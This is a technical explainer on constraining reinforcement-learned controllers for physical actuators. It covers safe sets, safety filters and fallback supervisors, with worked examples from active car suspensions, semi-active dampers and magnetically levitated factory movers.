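# Safe Learning Control of Physical Actuators in Robots, Suspensions and Factories

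## How a learned controller drives a machine, and how it can be constrained

An actuator is the part of a machine that turns a command into force or motion, such as a motor, hydraulic cylinder, valve or electromagnet. A control loop drives it by measuring the machine's state, computing a command and applying it, many times a second. For most of the history of automation, engineers computed the command with a few handwritten equations and tuned their constants. In a learned controller, also called a policy, training produces the mapping from measurements to commands, usually as a neural network. Much of that training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the policy tries commands, a formula scores the results with a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the reward.

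Training can produce controllers for jobs that nobody can write good equations for, like walking on loose ground or pushing a box of unknown weight. But nobody can tell by inspecting a neural network what it will command in a situation that training did not cover. Machines have constraints, meaning limits on position, speed, force, current, temperature or distance, and breaking one can bend metal or injure someone. So engineers add supervisors, which are any components outside the policy that can change, replace or stop its commands.

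### Loops inside loops

A policy rarely drives a motor directly. An ordinary servo axis in a factory already has three loops, one inside another. The outermost compares the position with its target and sets a target speed. The middle loop compares the actual speed with that target and sets a target torque, which in an electric motor means a target current. The innermost adjusts the voltage until that current flows. Each loop works well only if the one inside it is much faster. Very roughly, the position loop runs at 1,000 cycles a second (1 kHz) or less, the speed loop at a few kHz, and the current loop at 10 kHz or more.

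A learned controller usually goes on top of this stack as one more, slower loop. In *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning*, Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues (2023) ran their policies at 60 Hz on a seven-joint Franka Emika Panda arm, above a 1 kHz controller. In *FAITH* (2026), a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints receives laser scans of its surroundings at 10 Hz, a policy sets joint targets at 50 Hz, and a joint controller tracks them at 1 kHz. *RGB* (2026) adds an optimiser between the policy and the joint controller. The policy proposes joint positions at 50 Hz, the optimiser refines them about 280 times a second by simulating their effects, and the joint controller turns the result into torque at 500 Hz.

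A 50 Hz policy issues a new command every 20 ms. Between commands, a 1 kHz joint controller runs twenty cycles towards the same target, and an axis moving at 1 m/s travels 20 mm. If something goes wrong during that time, only the faster control loops can respond.

### What the policy outputs

The most common output is a target for the faster loops to pursue. Most learned controllers for four-legged robots, according to the review *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), output a target angle for each joint, and the motor then produces

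torque = Kp × (target angle − measured angle) − Kd × measured speed

The gain Kp acts like the stiffness of a spring that pulls the joint towards the target, and the gain Kd acts like a damper. A typical accident happens when the target lies beyond an obstacle and the spring keeps pulling. If the target is 0.3 radians (17 degrees) beyond a table top and Kp is 100 newton-metres per radian, the joint pushes against the table with a torque of 30 newton-metres for as long as the target stays there.

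Velocity targets fail differently. A position target that nobody updates holds the arm still, while a velocity target that nobody updates keeps it moving, so velocity interfaces need a timeout. They do seem to survive the move from simulation to hardware better. Aljalbout and colleagues compared 13 kinds of output on reaching and pushing tasks, and counted how often a policy's commands broke the arm's motion limits. These are some of their results for pushing a box:

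| Policy output | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Steps that broke a motion limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 87% | 4% | 100% |
| Joint position, in small steps from the last target | 90% | 36% | 3% |
| Joint velocity | 97% | 90% | 66% |
| Joint torque | 40% | too dangerous to run | 89% |

Stepping from the last target limits how far the target can jump in one cycle, which explains the 3%, but it did not make the policy good at the task. Although the velocity policies performed the task well, they still broke limits on two steps in three, so a rate limiter and a 5 Hz low-pass filter had to smooth their commands on the real arm. Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the comparison with camera input in *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* and again found joint velocity best. For the real arm,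 they scaled the velocity commands down to a fifth or less of their size in simulation.

A policy that outputs torque has no feedback loop beneath it, so any error in the simulated dynamics directly affects the motion. Aljalbout and colleagues tried penalties and higher policy rates, but their torque policies for pushing stayed too jerky to run next to a rigid table. However, in *Torque-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Task-and-Robot Agnostic Learning on Bipedal Robots*, Kim, Berseth and colleagues (2023) got a torque policy to work on a real human-sized biped. They argued that torque control gives way naturally on contact and so narrows the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a controller's behaviour in simulation and on the machine. A walking robot and an arm pressed against a table may work best with different interfaces.

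A policy can also output the gains, as in *Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space* (2019), where it sets the arm's stiffness. In the table-top example, doubling Kp doubles the force on the table even if the target stays the same. Capping the gains helps less than one would expect, because a policy can keep moving its target to raise or lower the force. In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) trained one policy that held its pose stiffly with soft gains and another that yielded easily with stiff gains.

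At one extreme, the policy only adds a correction to the output of a conventional controller. Clipping that correction to a tenth of the actuator's range, for example, limits how much the policy can add, but a badly timed correction within that limit can still make the loop oscillate. At the other extreme, the policy sets raw currents or voltages, so no inner loop remains to catch an overcurrent, and the network has to run thousands of times a second.

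### Why a position limit involves speed

An axis that slides towards the end of its track at 1 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs v²/(2b) = 1/(2 × 5) = 0.1 m to stop, where v is the speed and b the braking deceleration. If the brakes take 10 ms to act, the axis covers another 0.01 m at full speed, so it needs 0.11 m in all.

If it is instead 0.10 m from the end, still moving at 1 m/s with the same delay, it has not yet broken any limit. After 10 ms it has 0.09 m left, and even under full braking it hits the end stop at √(1 − 2 × 5 × 0.09), about 0.32 m/s. A rule that only compares position with the end of the track would not raise an alarm until the impact.

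What the supervisor has to guard is therefore the safe set, the states from which the machine can still keep its constraints at all later times. With x for the distance left and T for the delay, the safe set of this axis, while it moves towards the end, is every pair (x, v) with

x ≥ v·T + v²/(2b)

Solving the same condition for speed gives a limit that falls as the axis nears the end of its travel: v ≤ −bT + √(b²T² + 2bx). The limit is 0.66 m/s at 50 mm from the end and 0.27 m/s at 10 mm.

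In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) derive the same curve without the delay. They distinguish the constraint set (the car has not hit the wall) from the safe set (the car can still avoid hitting it). In their example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour is only in the constraint set.

The formula's result is only as accurate as its inputs. If a heavier load reduces the deceleration to 4 m/s², the axis needs 0.135 m to stop. At 2 m/s with the original deceleration, it needs 0.42 m, since braking distance grows with the square of speed. The age of a measurement also adds to the delay. A laser scan that arrives ten times a second can be 0.1 s out of date, which at 1 m/s adds another 0.1 m, as much as the braking distance at the original deceleration.

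For one axis, the safe set can be written as a one-line formula. Nobody has such a formula for a robot with 29 joints, so the usual approach is to pick a manoeuvre that ought to end safely, such as full braking, and simulate it from the current state. The state counts as safe if the simulation breaks no limit and ends somewhere the machine can stay. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that this test can interrupt a policy that would have been safe without intervention, because it checks whether the emergency manoeuvre would work, not whether the policy would.

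### Three ways to constrain learning

The simplest way to constrain a learned controller is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the machine breaks a limit. Training then favors breaking the limit whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. If a fast move earns 12 points and the penalty for bumping the end stop is 10, the policy learns to bump the end stop. If the penalty is 10,000, the policy may learn to stay at the far end of the track and do nothing. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, grade methods by whether they guarantee a constraint, keep it with a stated probability, or only encourage it, and penalties fall in the last group.

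The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) takes the limit out of the reward. A Markov decision process is the standard model behind RL: in state s the policy issues command u, collects reward r, and the machine moves to a next state whose probability depends only on s and u. The constrained version adds a cost c, for instance 1 for every step on which the machine breaks a limit, and a budget d:

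maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, uₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, uₜ)] ≤ d

E stands for the average over many runs, and γ is a discount factor just below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Many algorithms solve this by turning the cost back into a penalty, whose weight rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. Gu, Yang and colleagues list two variants in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*. One bounds the average cost per step, and the other bounds the probability that a run exceeds its budget.

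A limit on average violations still permits individual ones, and at machine control rates these can be frequent. A limit of one violation per 1,000 steps allows one every second at 1 kHz, or 3,600 an hour. At 50 Hz, it allows one every 20 seconds. A motor may survive a one-millisecond overcurrent every second, but hitting a person next to the arm every 20 seconds is unacceptable. The average also doesn't show how violations are distributed. A thousand 1,000-step runs with one violation each have the same average as 999 clean runs and one run in violation at every step. Discounting weakens the constraint further by giving later violations less weight. With γ = 0.99, a violation half a second into a 1 kHz run counts for 0.7% as much as one at the start.

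*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its constraint applies to the expected cost and gives no guarantee for each individual run. Its theorem shows that, with high probability, the average cost stays within budget. Setting the budget to zero would address this, but *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports that existing methods then either keep violating the constraint or become so cautious that they barely do the task. It proposes an algorithm designed for a zero budget.

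The remaining way is to check every command before it reaches the machine. If each command to the axis above holds for the 10 ms, a proposed acceleration passes only if the axis could still brake to a halt on the remaining track after those 10 ms. At 1 m/s with 0.12 m left, any acceleration up to 4.8 m/s² passes. With 0.115 m left the limit is 2.4 m/s², and at 0.11 m the axis may hold its speed but not increase it. With less track than that, only braking passes. A safety filter is a supervisor that applies such a rule and otherwise leaves the command unchanged. For machines with many joints, it typically solves a small optimisation problem in each cycle. Its limits are commonly written using control barrier functions, which measure how far the state is from the edge of the safe set.

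*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that filtering need not spoil learning, which had been the strongest argument against it. If the filter intervenes only when a command would take the machine out of the largest possible safe set, a policy trained and used behind that filter can do as well in the long run as the best safe policy. In the paper's simulated tests, there were no violations during training. However, the theorem assumes a perfect filter, which requires knowing the exact safe set, and for a complicated machine that set is unknown. Real filters rely either on a model of the machine, erring towards caution, or on a learned estimate of danger. *FAITH* uses a learned estimate and, according to its limitations section, learning errors leave the controller without a formal guarantee. Checking every command enforces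 a hard limit only if the check is correct, and Brunke and colleagues place learned checks of this kind in the same grade as penalties.

### Where the supervisor goes and what it can do

A supervisor can act on the policy's inputs. *Shield-Loco* (2026) simulates a walking robot's policy following the planned footholds. If the simulation breaks a constraint, the supervisor searches for other footholds and gives those to the policy. The policy still issues the joint commands, which keeps the gait natural, but the protection depends on correctly predicting how the policy will react.

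More often the supervisor goes between the policy and the joint controller, where it can examine each target and run faster than the policy. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes such an arrangement, in which an independent mechanism lets a command through only if it is admissible and recent enough, since a command that was correct 200 ms ago can be wrong now.

Torque clamps and rate limiters sit below the joint controller. They are simple and fast, and no upstream command can bypass them, but a clamp on one motor has no information about the table in front of the arm. A clamp can also weaken the protection above it. If it limits the braking torque so that the axis slows at 4 m/s² when the supervisor's formula assumes 5, the supervisor enforces the wrong safe set. Last, a separate channel outside the loop can stop the machine or cut its power, and safety standards require the manufacturer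 to show how reliable that function is.

Wherever it is placed, a supervisor can correct the command, switch to another controller or stop the machine. Correction disturbs the work least. In the method Kim and colleagues call Backup CBF, the machine receives the allowed command closest to the one the policy proposed. Switching is cruder but easier to verify. If the policy's command fails the check, a simpler, trusted fallback controller takes over. The methods that Kim and colleagues compare differ in how soon they switch. Model Predictive Shielding checks whether the fallback would still work after one more cycle of the policy, whereas gatekeeper looks for the longest stretch of the policy after which the fallback would still work. Gatekeeper therefore intervenes no more often than Model Predictive Shielding, and sometimes less often. Designers also have to choose when control returns to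 the policy. Hobbs and colleagues call a switch latched if the fallback stays in control until a stated release condition holds, and unlatched if the policy regains control as soon as the state is safe again.

Their opening example is a switch of this kind that saved a life. In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up. The system overrode a human pilot, but its logic would have been the same for a neural network.

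A filter can also combine correction and switching. The one in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) first searches for a safe command near the policy's own, and switches to a fallback policy if the search fails.

Stopping the machine is the oldest safety measure and the easiest to explain, and it works if standing still is safe. Azimi and colleagues ended a trial whenever the gripper left a fixed workspace. This works for an arm bolted to a table. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circling pattern as its safe state.

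### Training and use

Safety during training and safety in use are different problems, and a method can solve one without solving the other. Violations in simulation do no physical damage. Aljalbout and colleagues trained more than 20,000 policies in simulation while tuning their set-up, and tested more than 1,500 on the real arm. But a policy trained this way without a safety filter has never been overridden. Oh and colleagues describe earlier studies in which adding a filter later made the machine chatter back and forth, because the policy kept proposing the forbidden command and the filter kept overriding it. They therefore advise training and running the policy behind the same filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* does so and reports that the policy learns to avoid needless overrides. However, a policy that has always had a filter to catch its mistakes has had no reason to avoid them,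 so a clean training record does not show that the filter can be safely removed.

Learning deteriorated massively when Aljalbout and colleagues put their rate limiter into the simulator, which seems to contradict this advice. This is probably because a rate limiter's effect depends on the previous command, which their policy did not receive as an input, so the same command in what looked like the same state had different results. The filter in the proof by Oh and colleagues depends only on the current state, unlike a rate limiter. If a supervisor stores past information, the policy should probably receive that information as an input.

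When RL trains directly on a real machine, without a simulator, its first commands are close to random. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that methods based on expected cost guarantee safety only once training has converged. The supervisor therefore has to be in place before the first command and be able to handle a policy that has not learned anything yet.

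## Active car suspension: a supervisor that checks each exploratory force

Engineers have good equations for a car suspension, so a supervisor can predict what a random force will do before the actuator applies it. This makes a suspension a good first example of training with a supervisor from the first command.

In an ordinary car, a spring and a damper connect each wheel to the body. An active suspension adds a hydraulic, pneumatic or electric actuator, which pushes the wheel and the body apart or pulls them together.

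### The quarter-car model

Most studies of suspension control model one wheel and the quarter of the body above it. The body (mass m_b) rests on a spring of stiffness k and a damper with coefficient c. Below them is the wheel (mass m_w), which stands on the tyre. The model treats the tyre as another, much stiffer spring (stiffness k_t). With z for height above the rest position, v for speed, a for acceleration and F for the actuator force, Newton's second law gives

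m_b·a_b = −k(z_b − z_w) − c(v_b − v_w) + F

m_w·a_w = k(z_b − z_w) + c(v_b − v_w) − k_t(z_w − z_road) − F

F appears with opposite signs because the actuator pushes the body and the wheel equally hard in opposite directions. *Enhancing Mechanical Safety in Suspension Systems* (Shaqarin and Noack, 2024) uses typical values of 300 kg for the body, 45 kg for the wheel, 40,000 N/m for the suspension spring and 150,000 N/m for the tyre. With these numbers, the body bounces about 1.6 times a second.

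A comfortable ride means little body acceleration. If a controller chose F to cancel every change in the spring and damper forces on the body, the body would stay level over a 10 cm bump, and the suspension would have to take up all 10 cm. If it has less travel than that, it hits its end stop.

The same F also cancels the spring and damper forces on the wheel, which leaves m_w·a_w = −k_t(z_w − z_road). This describes a 45 kg mass bouncing on a stiff spring about nine times a second with no damping. At rest, the car's weight compresses the tyre by 23 mm, so if the wheel bounces more than 23 mm above its rest height over the road, the tyre leaves the ground and cannot brake or steer. A controller therefore has to give up some comfort to limit suspension travel and keep the tyre on the road.

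### A conventional controller with a learned correction

Li, Chu and Kalabić (2019), in *Dynamics-Enabled Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for this problem while a supervisor checked each force. They simulated a laboratory rig, the Quanser Active Suspension Station, with four limits. The suspension may extend by at most 15 mm, the tyre may compress by at most 15 mm beyond its rest position, the body may accelerate by at most 2 m/s², and the actuator may push or pull with at most 10 N. (The suspension also has a limit in the other direction, but at 1 m it limits nothing on a rig of this size.)

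A conventional controller, a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), runs throughout. It multiplies each measured position and speed by a fixed gain and sums the results to get a force. The gains are chosen to minimise a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared force. The policy adds a correction to the LQR force, so the suspension works tolerably even before the policy has learned anything. However, the LQR design only penalises large deviations, so the controller can break the limits by itself.

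The supervisor checks whether all the limits can still be kept after a proposed correction. Li and colleagues do most of the computation for this check before training starts. They compute the set of all combinations of a state and N successive corrections that keep every limit for N steps and end in a state from which the LQR controller can keep the limits on its own. Because the model and the limits are linear, a list of linear inequalities describes this set.

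In each control step, the supervisor receives the current state and the proposed correction, which leaves only the N − 1 later corrections to choose. It solves a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear cost and linear limits, to find the smallest later corrections that satisfy all the inequalities. If none exist, the supervisor rejects the proposed correction, even if it would break no limit in this step. Otherwise, the total size E of the later corrections measures the effort needed to stay within the limits after this command. Training subtracts a multiple of E from the reward, so the reward falls as the suspension gets closer to breaking its limits.

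The road ahead is unknown, so the calculation relies on assumptions about it. It treats ordinary roughness as random noise and requires the limits to hold with a chosen probability. For potholes and speed bumps, it assumes the worst possible jumps, but only during the first few steps of each prediction. Li and colleagues concede that this makes no sense in theory, because a new worst case could arrive at every step. They defend it as practical if jumps are rare enough that the effect of one dies down before the next arrives. The paper's guarantee of safe exploration therefore holds with the chosen probability, for a linear model, on roads where the bumps are not too close together.

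### What happens to a rejected force

When the supervisor rejects a correction, it applies a random admissible one instead. To draw it, the supervisor starts from a point that satisfies the inequalities, picks a random direction, moves a random part of the way to the boundary and repeats this several times. The paper's text once describes the result as the closest safe command, which doesn't match this algorithm. Random commands give the policy experience from the whole admissible region, while the closest safe command would always lie on the boundary. Random forces would probably be unpleasant for passengers, so the rule suits training better than driving.

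The learning algorithm is deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which many suspension studies use. It trains a critic network to estimate how much reward will follow from a command in a given state, and an actor network, which is the policy, to output commands with high estimated reward. DDPG can learn from commands that the actor did not output, so the random replacement and its real outcome go into the training data like any other experience.

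With that alone, the critic would have no data on rejected forces, because the actuator never applies them, and could rate them highly. Li and colleagues therefore store a second, invented record with the same state, the rejected force and a reward of −100. A test run of 500 steps ends with a total reward of about −16 to −24, so the penalty for one rejected force is about four to six times as large as the total for a run.

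Bumps still caused difficulty, because a policy learns how often jumps come on average, while violations tend to happen when several come close together. Li and colleagues therefore trained two policies. The optimising policy may add up to 2 N and has a small weight on the effort E. The cautious policy may add up to 1 N, has a larger weight on E and receives an extra input that indicates whether a jump has just occurred. A combined controller uses the cautious policy after a jump and the optimising policy otherwise. They then tested all of these, and the LQR controller alone, on 500 simulated runs:

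| Controller | Runs that broke a limit | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Optimising policy | 1.9% | −16.04 |
| Cautious policy | 0% | −24.01 |
| Both, combined | 0% | −23.14 |
| LQR alone | 1.8% | −23.61 |

The return is the total reward of a run, so a value closer to zero is better. (Since 1.9% of 500 is nine and a half runs, one of these figures must be slightly off.)

The supervisor was off during these tests, so the table measures how well the policies had learned the limits and is no evidence of how well the supervisor enforces them. The optimising policy cut the cost by a third compared with LQR but broke limits just as often. The combined controller had no violations but kept only 0.47 of the 7.57 points the optimising policy had gained. The returns exclude every run with a violation, so the optimising policy's best figure does not reflect its worst runs.

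In the five-run tests during training, the optimising policy had no violations after the 20th episode. The 1.9% violation rate appeared only in the 500 runs. Likewise, zero violations in 500 runs does not prove that the true rate is zero. Li and colleagues left tests on the physical rig to future work.

### How a filter affects learning

If the policy proposes one force and the actuator applies another, the training algorithm needs a rule for which force to credit with the result. Most safety filters replace a forbidden command with the closest allowed one, which is called projection. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how projection affects training.

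If the filter currently allows corrections up to 1.5 N, the actuator applies 1.5 N whether the policy outputs 1.6, 2 or 5 N, so the car's response and the reward are the same. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. DDPG improves its actor by shifting each command in the direction that raises the critic's rating, but above 1.5 N the rating is flat. If the policy outputs 2 N when the best correction is 0.8 N, nothing in the data moves the command toward 0.8 N.

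The harm this does depends on where the training algorithm places the filter. If the algorithm treats the filter as part of the machine, the critic rates the proposed commands, and the flat region does harm only if the critic reproduces it accurately. An inaccurate critic can help, because a neural network tends to blur the edge of that region, and the blurred edge has a slope that can lead the policy back.

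If the algorithm treats the filter as the last layer of the policy, the critic rates only the commands that the machine received. Training then has to calculate how a small change in the proposed command would change the applied one. When the filter has moved a proposal to the boundary of the allowed region, a small change perpendicular to that boundary doesn't affect the applied command. With several actuators, the policy can still learn to move along the boundary. A quarter-car has only one force to control, so the policy learns nothing from a step in which the filter corrects that force.

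Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable result is the same in both arrangements, which fits the proof by Oh and colleagues that a perfect filter need not reduce performance. That result is hard to reach by gradual improvement. Markgraf and colleagues tested both arrangements in four simulated tasks with TD3, a refinement of DDPG. Treating the filter as part of the machine worked clearly better for balancing a quadrotor, steering around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. On a pendulum, the two arrangements did about equally well. Several runs with the filter inside the policy never converged.

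The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and the applied command, which gives the flat region a slope again. With a suitable version of this penalty, putting the filter inside the policy matched or beat treating it as part of the machine, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. On the pendulum, too large a penalty weight made the results much worse when the filter counted as part of the machine. On the obstacle task, where the best route passes close to the forbidden region, every remedy slightly worsened the results of A2C, another learning algorithm. The remedies may also worsen results for a suspension that needs its full travel on a big bump.

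Li and colleagues use a fixed penalty of −100, which is the same for a force slightly over the boundary as for a wildly excessive one. Markgraf and colleagues report that proportional penalties often worked better than fixed ones or none in earlier experiments, including some on real quadrotors. The effort term E partly makes up for the lack of a proportional penalty, because it provides a slope on the allowed side of the boundary.

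### Limits in later suspension controllers

Later learned suspension controllers mostly limit the policy's output and otherwise rely on the reward. In *Physics-Guided Reinforcement Learning System for Realistic Vehicle Active Suspension Control*, Nhu, Le and colleagues (2024) let the policy choose an extra stiffness between −2,500 and 5,000 N/m and an extra damping between −600 and 600 Ns/m in a simulated quarter-car. The network's last layer keeps the values within these ranges. Compared with a passive suspension, the policy reduced average body speed by 44% and average body acceleration by 17%.

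Those bounds apply only to the coefficients, though, and the force is a coefficient multiplied by a movement. If the body moves twice as far and twice as fast, the same coefficients give twice the force. The reward depends only on the body's vertical speed, so it does not penalise the suspension hitting its end stops or the tyre leaving the road. The policy also takes the road's vertical speed as an input, which a real car cannot easily measure.

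*Residual DDPG Control with Error-Aware Reward Rescaling for Active Suspension* (Zhang, Abd Rahman and Zulkarnain, 2025) limits the learned policy's force to 1,000 N in either direction. A conventional PID controller, which reacts to the size, duration and rate of change of an error, adds its own force. The paper is inconsistent about which force is the correction, but the actuator gets the sum either way. On a simulated 5 cm wave road, the root-mean-square body acceleration was 7.11 m/s² with a passive suspension, 5.24 with PID, 4.62 with the policy and 3.53 with both. Suspension travel appears only as a term in the reward, so a policy can use more travel to improve comfort. Unlike the arrangement by Li and colleagues, this one has a conventional controller in the loop but nothing that checks the combined force.

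A policy can also command the parts of an actuator directly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning–Based Control Strategy for Electro-Hydrostatic Active Suspension* (Wang, Guo and Deng, 2025), it controls the pump and valve of a hydraulic actuator. The policy outperformed an iterative version of LQR in a simulation of the full car, with a body that can heave, pitch and roll on four wheels. *Digital Twin-based Control Co-Design of Full Vehicle Active Suspensions* (2025) also simulates a full car, on the grounds that the quarter-car model oversimplifies real vehicle dynamics.

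A much cruder bound can also work. *Sim-to-real transfer of active suspension control using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) describes a policy for a vehicle that drives to a target position and can raise and lower its suspension arms. To prevent the vehicle from overturning, the designers limited the policy to half of the suspension's range, from 0 to 0.25 m, and 30% of the arms' full speed. Conventional PID controllers then moved the actuators. This protection needs no prediction or optimiser, but it gives up half of the travel even where the vehicle could have used it safely.

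Barrier functions use the available travel better because the limit they impose depends on speed. Shaqarin and Noack applied one to suspension travel, though with a controller that is not learned. An LQR controller computes a force, and a small quadratic program changes it as little as possible to keep the travel within its limit and the force within ±10,000 N. The barrier function is the travel left minus v²/(2α). This is the braking rule for an axis near the end of its track, without the delay and with a constant α in place of the braking deceleration. The program also includes a goal of slowing the body's vertical motion, which can be relaxed when it conflicts with the travel limit.

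In simulation, with a new force every 10 ms, the car drove over a 10 cm bump and into a 10 cm pothole. The LQR controller alone exceeded the suspension's travel limit in both cases, but the filtered version did not. On the bump, the body rose to about three times the bump's height with LQR alone and to about the bump's height with the filter. The barrier condition chattered because its formula switches sign whenever the suspension changes direction. A filter like this would work the same way with a policy in place of the LQR controller.

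The filter still needs an accurate model. *Learning High-Order Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes* (2024) shows this on a simulated quarter-car with a 6 cm displacement limit, where an LQR controller chooses the force and a barrier filter checks it. When the filter relied on an inaccurate model, the displacement exceeded the limit. When it used a model correction learned from measured data, along with an estimate of the correction's uncertainty, it performed as well as a filter with the true model.

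### Semi-active dampers, and a car on real roads

Semi-active suspensions are easier to test on real cars because their actuator is a valve that changes how strongly the damper resists. It can make the ride too hard or too soft, but it cannot push the car. In *Semi-Active Control of a Two-Phase Fluid Strut Suspension via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the policy picks one of ten valve openings from 10% to 100%, so it cannot close the valve completely. In simulation with an experimentally validated strut model, the policy improved comfort by 27% over the best fixed setting.

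In *BO-NRPPO*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further with a hardware-in-the-loop test, in which real control hardware runs against a simulated car. They report that their semi-active controller can run in real time and handles uncertain driving conditions. The controller improved comfort by up to 47% over a passive suspension and up to 43% over LQR, but these figures come from simulation.

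*Reinforcement Learning for Semi-Active Vertical Dynamics Control with Real-World Tests* (Ultsch, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2024) describes the most thorough real-vehicle test. The team, at the German Aerospace Center, put a learned controller into a hybrid production car with custom-made dampers and drove it on real roads. The controller had several simpler protective measures instead of a supervisor that checked each command.

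They began by measuring, on a test rig, how long the damper takes to respond to a change in current, which opens or closes its valve. The rear damper starts to stiffen 4 ms after a command and takes about another 10 ms to make most of the change. It starts to soften after 1.5 ms and takes about another 3.5 ms. The training simulation includes these delays. They trained a single policy on models of three corners of the car, because policies trained separately for each corner had made the car pitch and roll even when all four wheels moved together.

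The policy sets a target current for the valve, and the car's existing current controller, which was already proven, keeps the coil safe. Ultsch and colleagues decided against letting the policy control the valve's voltage directly, by setting how long it stays switched on in each cycle, because the current in the coil could have become too high.

Early policies produced jittery commands and large jumps in current while the damper was moving fast, which made noise and could have damaged the damper. Adding a penalty to the reward had little effect. Ultsch and colleagues then multiplied the rest of the reward by a factor that falls to zero when a large jump coincides with fast movement, so extra comfort could no longer make up for such a jump. They also kept only the policies whose comfort in simulation was at most 5% worse than a conventional controller's, and picked the four smoothest for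 the car.

For driving on roads, a safety module overrides the policy and sets a constant damper current known to be safe if the body pitches or rolls too fast or the car's stability control activates. This is a fallback controller in its simplest form. It checks the state of the car but not the policy's commands, which is probably enough for an actuator that cannot push.

The measurements come from a four-post rig, which shakes a standing car by its wheels and can repeat a road exactly. Ultsch and colleagues compared the policy with a conventional controller whose settings they had optimised in simulation. These are some of the differences, where a minus sign means that the policy did better:

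| Movement of the posts | Comfort measure | Road-holding measure |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth road, wheels out of step | −6.9% | −4.6% |
| Unpaved road, wheels out of step | +2.4% | −0.9% |
| Recording of a rough bump | −7.6% | −1.8% |
| Rising frequency, 50 mm/s | −2.9% | +1.7% |
| Rising frequency, 250 mm/s | +9.2% | −15.8% |

Over the nine road-like tests, comfort improved by 2.5% and road holding by 2.0% on average. Gains in simulation are far larger, but simulated studies often compare a policy with a passive suspension, which is much easier to beat than a well-tuned controller. The policy did worst in the tests with artificial waves of rising frequency. Ultsch and colleagues suspect that the cause was the discount factor of 0.99 per 1 ms step. With this factor, a reward 0.23 s in the future counts for less than 10% of its value, but a car body takes more than half a second to complete one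 bounce, so training gave little weight to slow movements.

On real roads, the only assessment was by an experienced test driver, who found the ride comfortable and the car stable even over extreme bumps. The safety module intervened as intended. Ultsch and colleagues made no measured comparison on these roads, because a car that hits a pothole on one pass may miss it on the next.

They also describe an earlier project that resembles the combined controller by Li and colleagues, with one policy for ordinary roughness, another for sudden impacts and a detector that switched between them. On a real test circuit, the policy for ordinary roughness kept body acceleration lower than both a conventional controller and a passive suspension did. The impact policy and the switch ran only in simulation.

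## Magnetically levitated factory movers: limits written into training

The damper controller in the road tests could fall back on a constant current because a car with a fixed damper setting still stands on its springs, but a magnetically levitated object has no such fallback. According to Earnshaw's theorem, static magnetic fields cannot hold a permanent magnet stably in every direction. If the currents in the coils stay constant, the magnet slides away, tips over or falls.

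On the maglev line to the airport in Changsha, China, the trains' electromagnets pull upwards towards the rail across a gap of 8 mm. At constant current, the pull is inversely proportional to the square of the gap x. If the gap widens by a small δ, the pull drops by a fraction 2δ/x and the train accelerates away from the rail at 2gδ/x, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, which widens the gap further. The model in *Suspension Regulation of Medium-low-speed Maglev Trains via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, You and colleagues, 2019) reduces to this formula for small deviations. At 8 mm, a deviation doubles about every 14 ms, and one of 0.1 mm grows to most of the gap's width in roughly a tenth of a second. The controller has to correct the current many times in that period.

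### A mover above coil tiles

The German company Beckhoff makes XPlanar, a system that carries goods through a factory on flat plates floating over square tiles. The plates, called movers, contain permanent magnets, and the controller needs no electronics in them. Each tile has 24 coil units and 50 sensors that measure the magnetic field along three axes. According to the operating instructions, Beckhoff's *XPlanar* (2025), the 155 mm square mover weighs 1.2 kg, floats at most 5 mm above the tile and can carry 1.5 kg at a height of 1 mm.

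Beckhoff's controller repeats three steps 4,000 times a second. It estimates the mover's position and orientation from the sensor readings, calculates the force and torque that would correct any error, and works out which coil currents produce them. Calculating the magnetic force exactly would take too long, so the third step uses a formula that holds when the rows of magnets line up with the coils. Partly for this reason, the mover may normally turn only 5° in either direction about its vertical axis (yaw). It can make a full turn only at a few symmetric points on the tiles.

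A team at Bielefeld University has replaced all three steps with a single neural network that takes the sensor readings and the target pose and outputs current commands. The tile's electronics do the only remaining step, turning each unit's command into currents in three coils.

### Copying the maker's controller

The team's first network learned by imitation. For *End-to-End Low-Level Neural Control of an Industrial-Grade 6D Magnetic Levitation System* (2025), Hartmann, Stranghöner and Neumann recorded Beckhoff's controller during 11,000 lift-offs of 1.5 s each, about 4.6 hours in all. They trained the network to output the same currents as the controller for the same readings.

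Simply copying the original controller failed to keep the mover in the air. A slightly wrong current puts the mover in a position the original controller would not have reached, where the network has no examples to follow, so its next error is larger. While recording, the team therefore repeatedly dragged the target pose away and snapped it back, so that the data included the original controller's recoveries. Even then, only one of three values for a setting that keeps the network's weights small produced a controller that consistently kept control on new trajectories.

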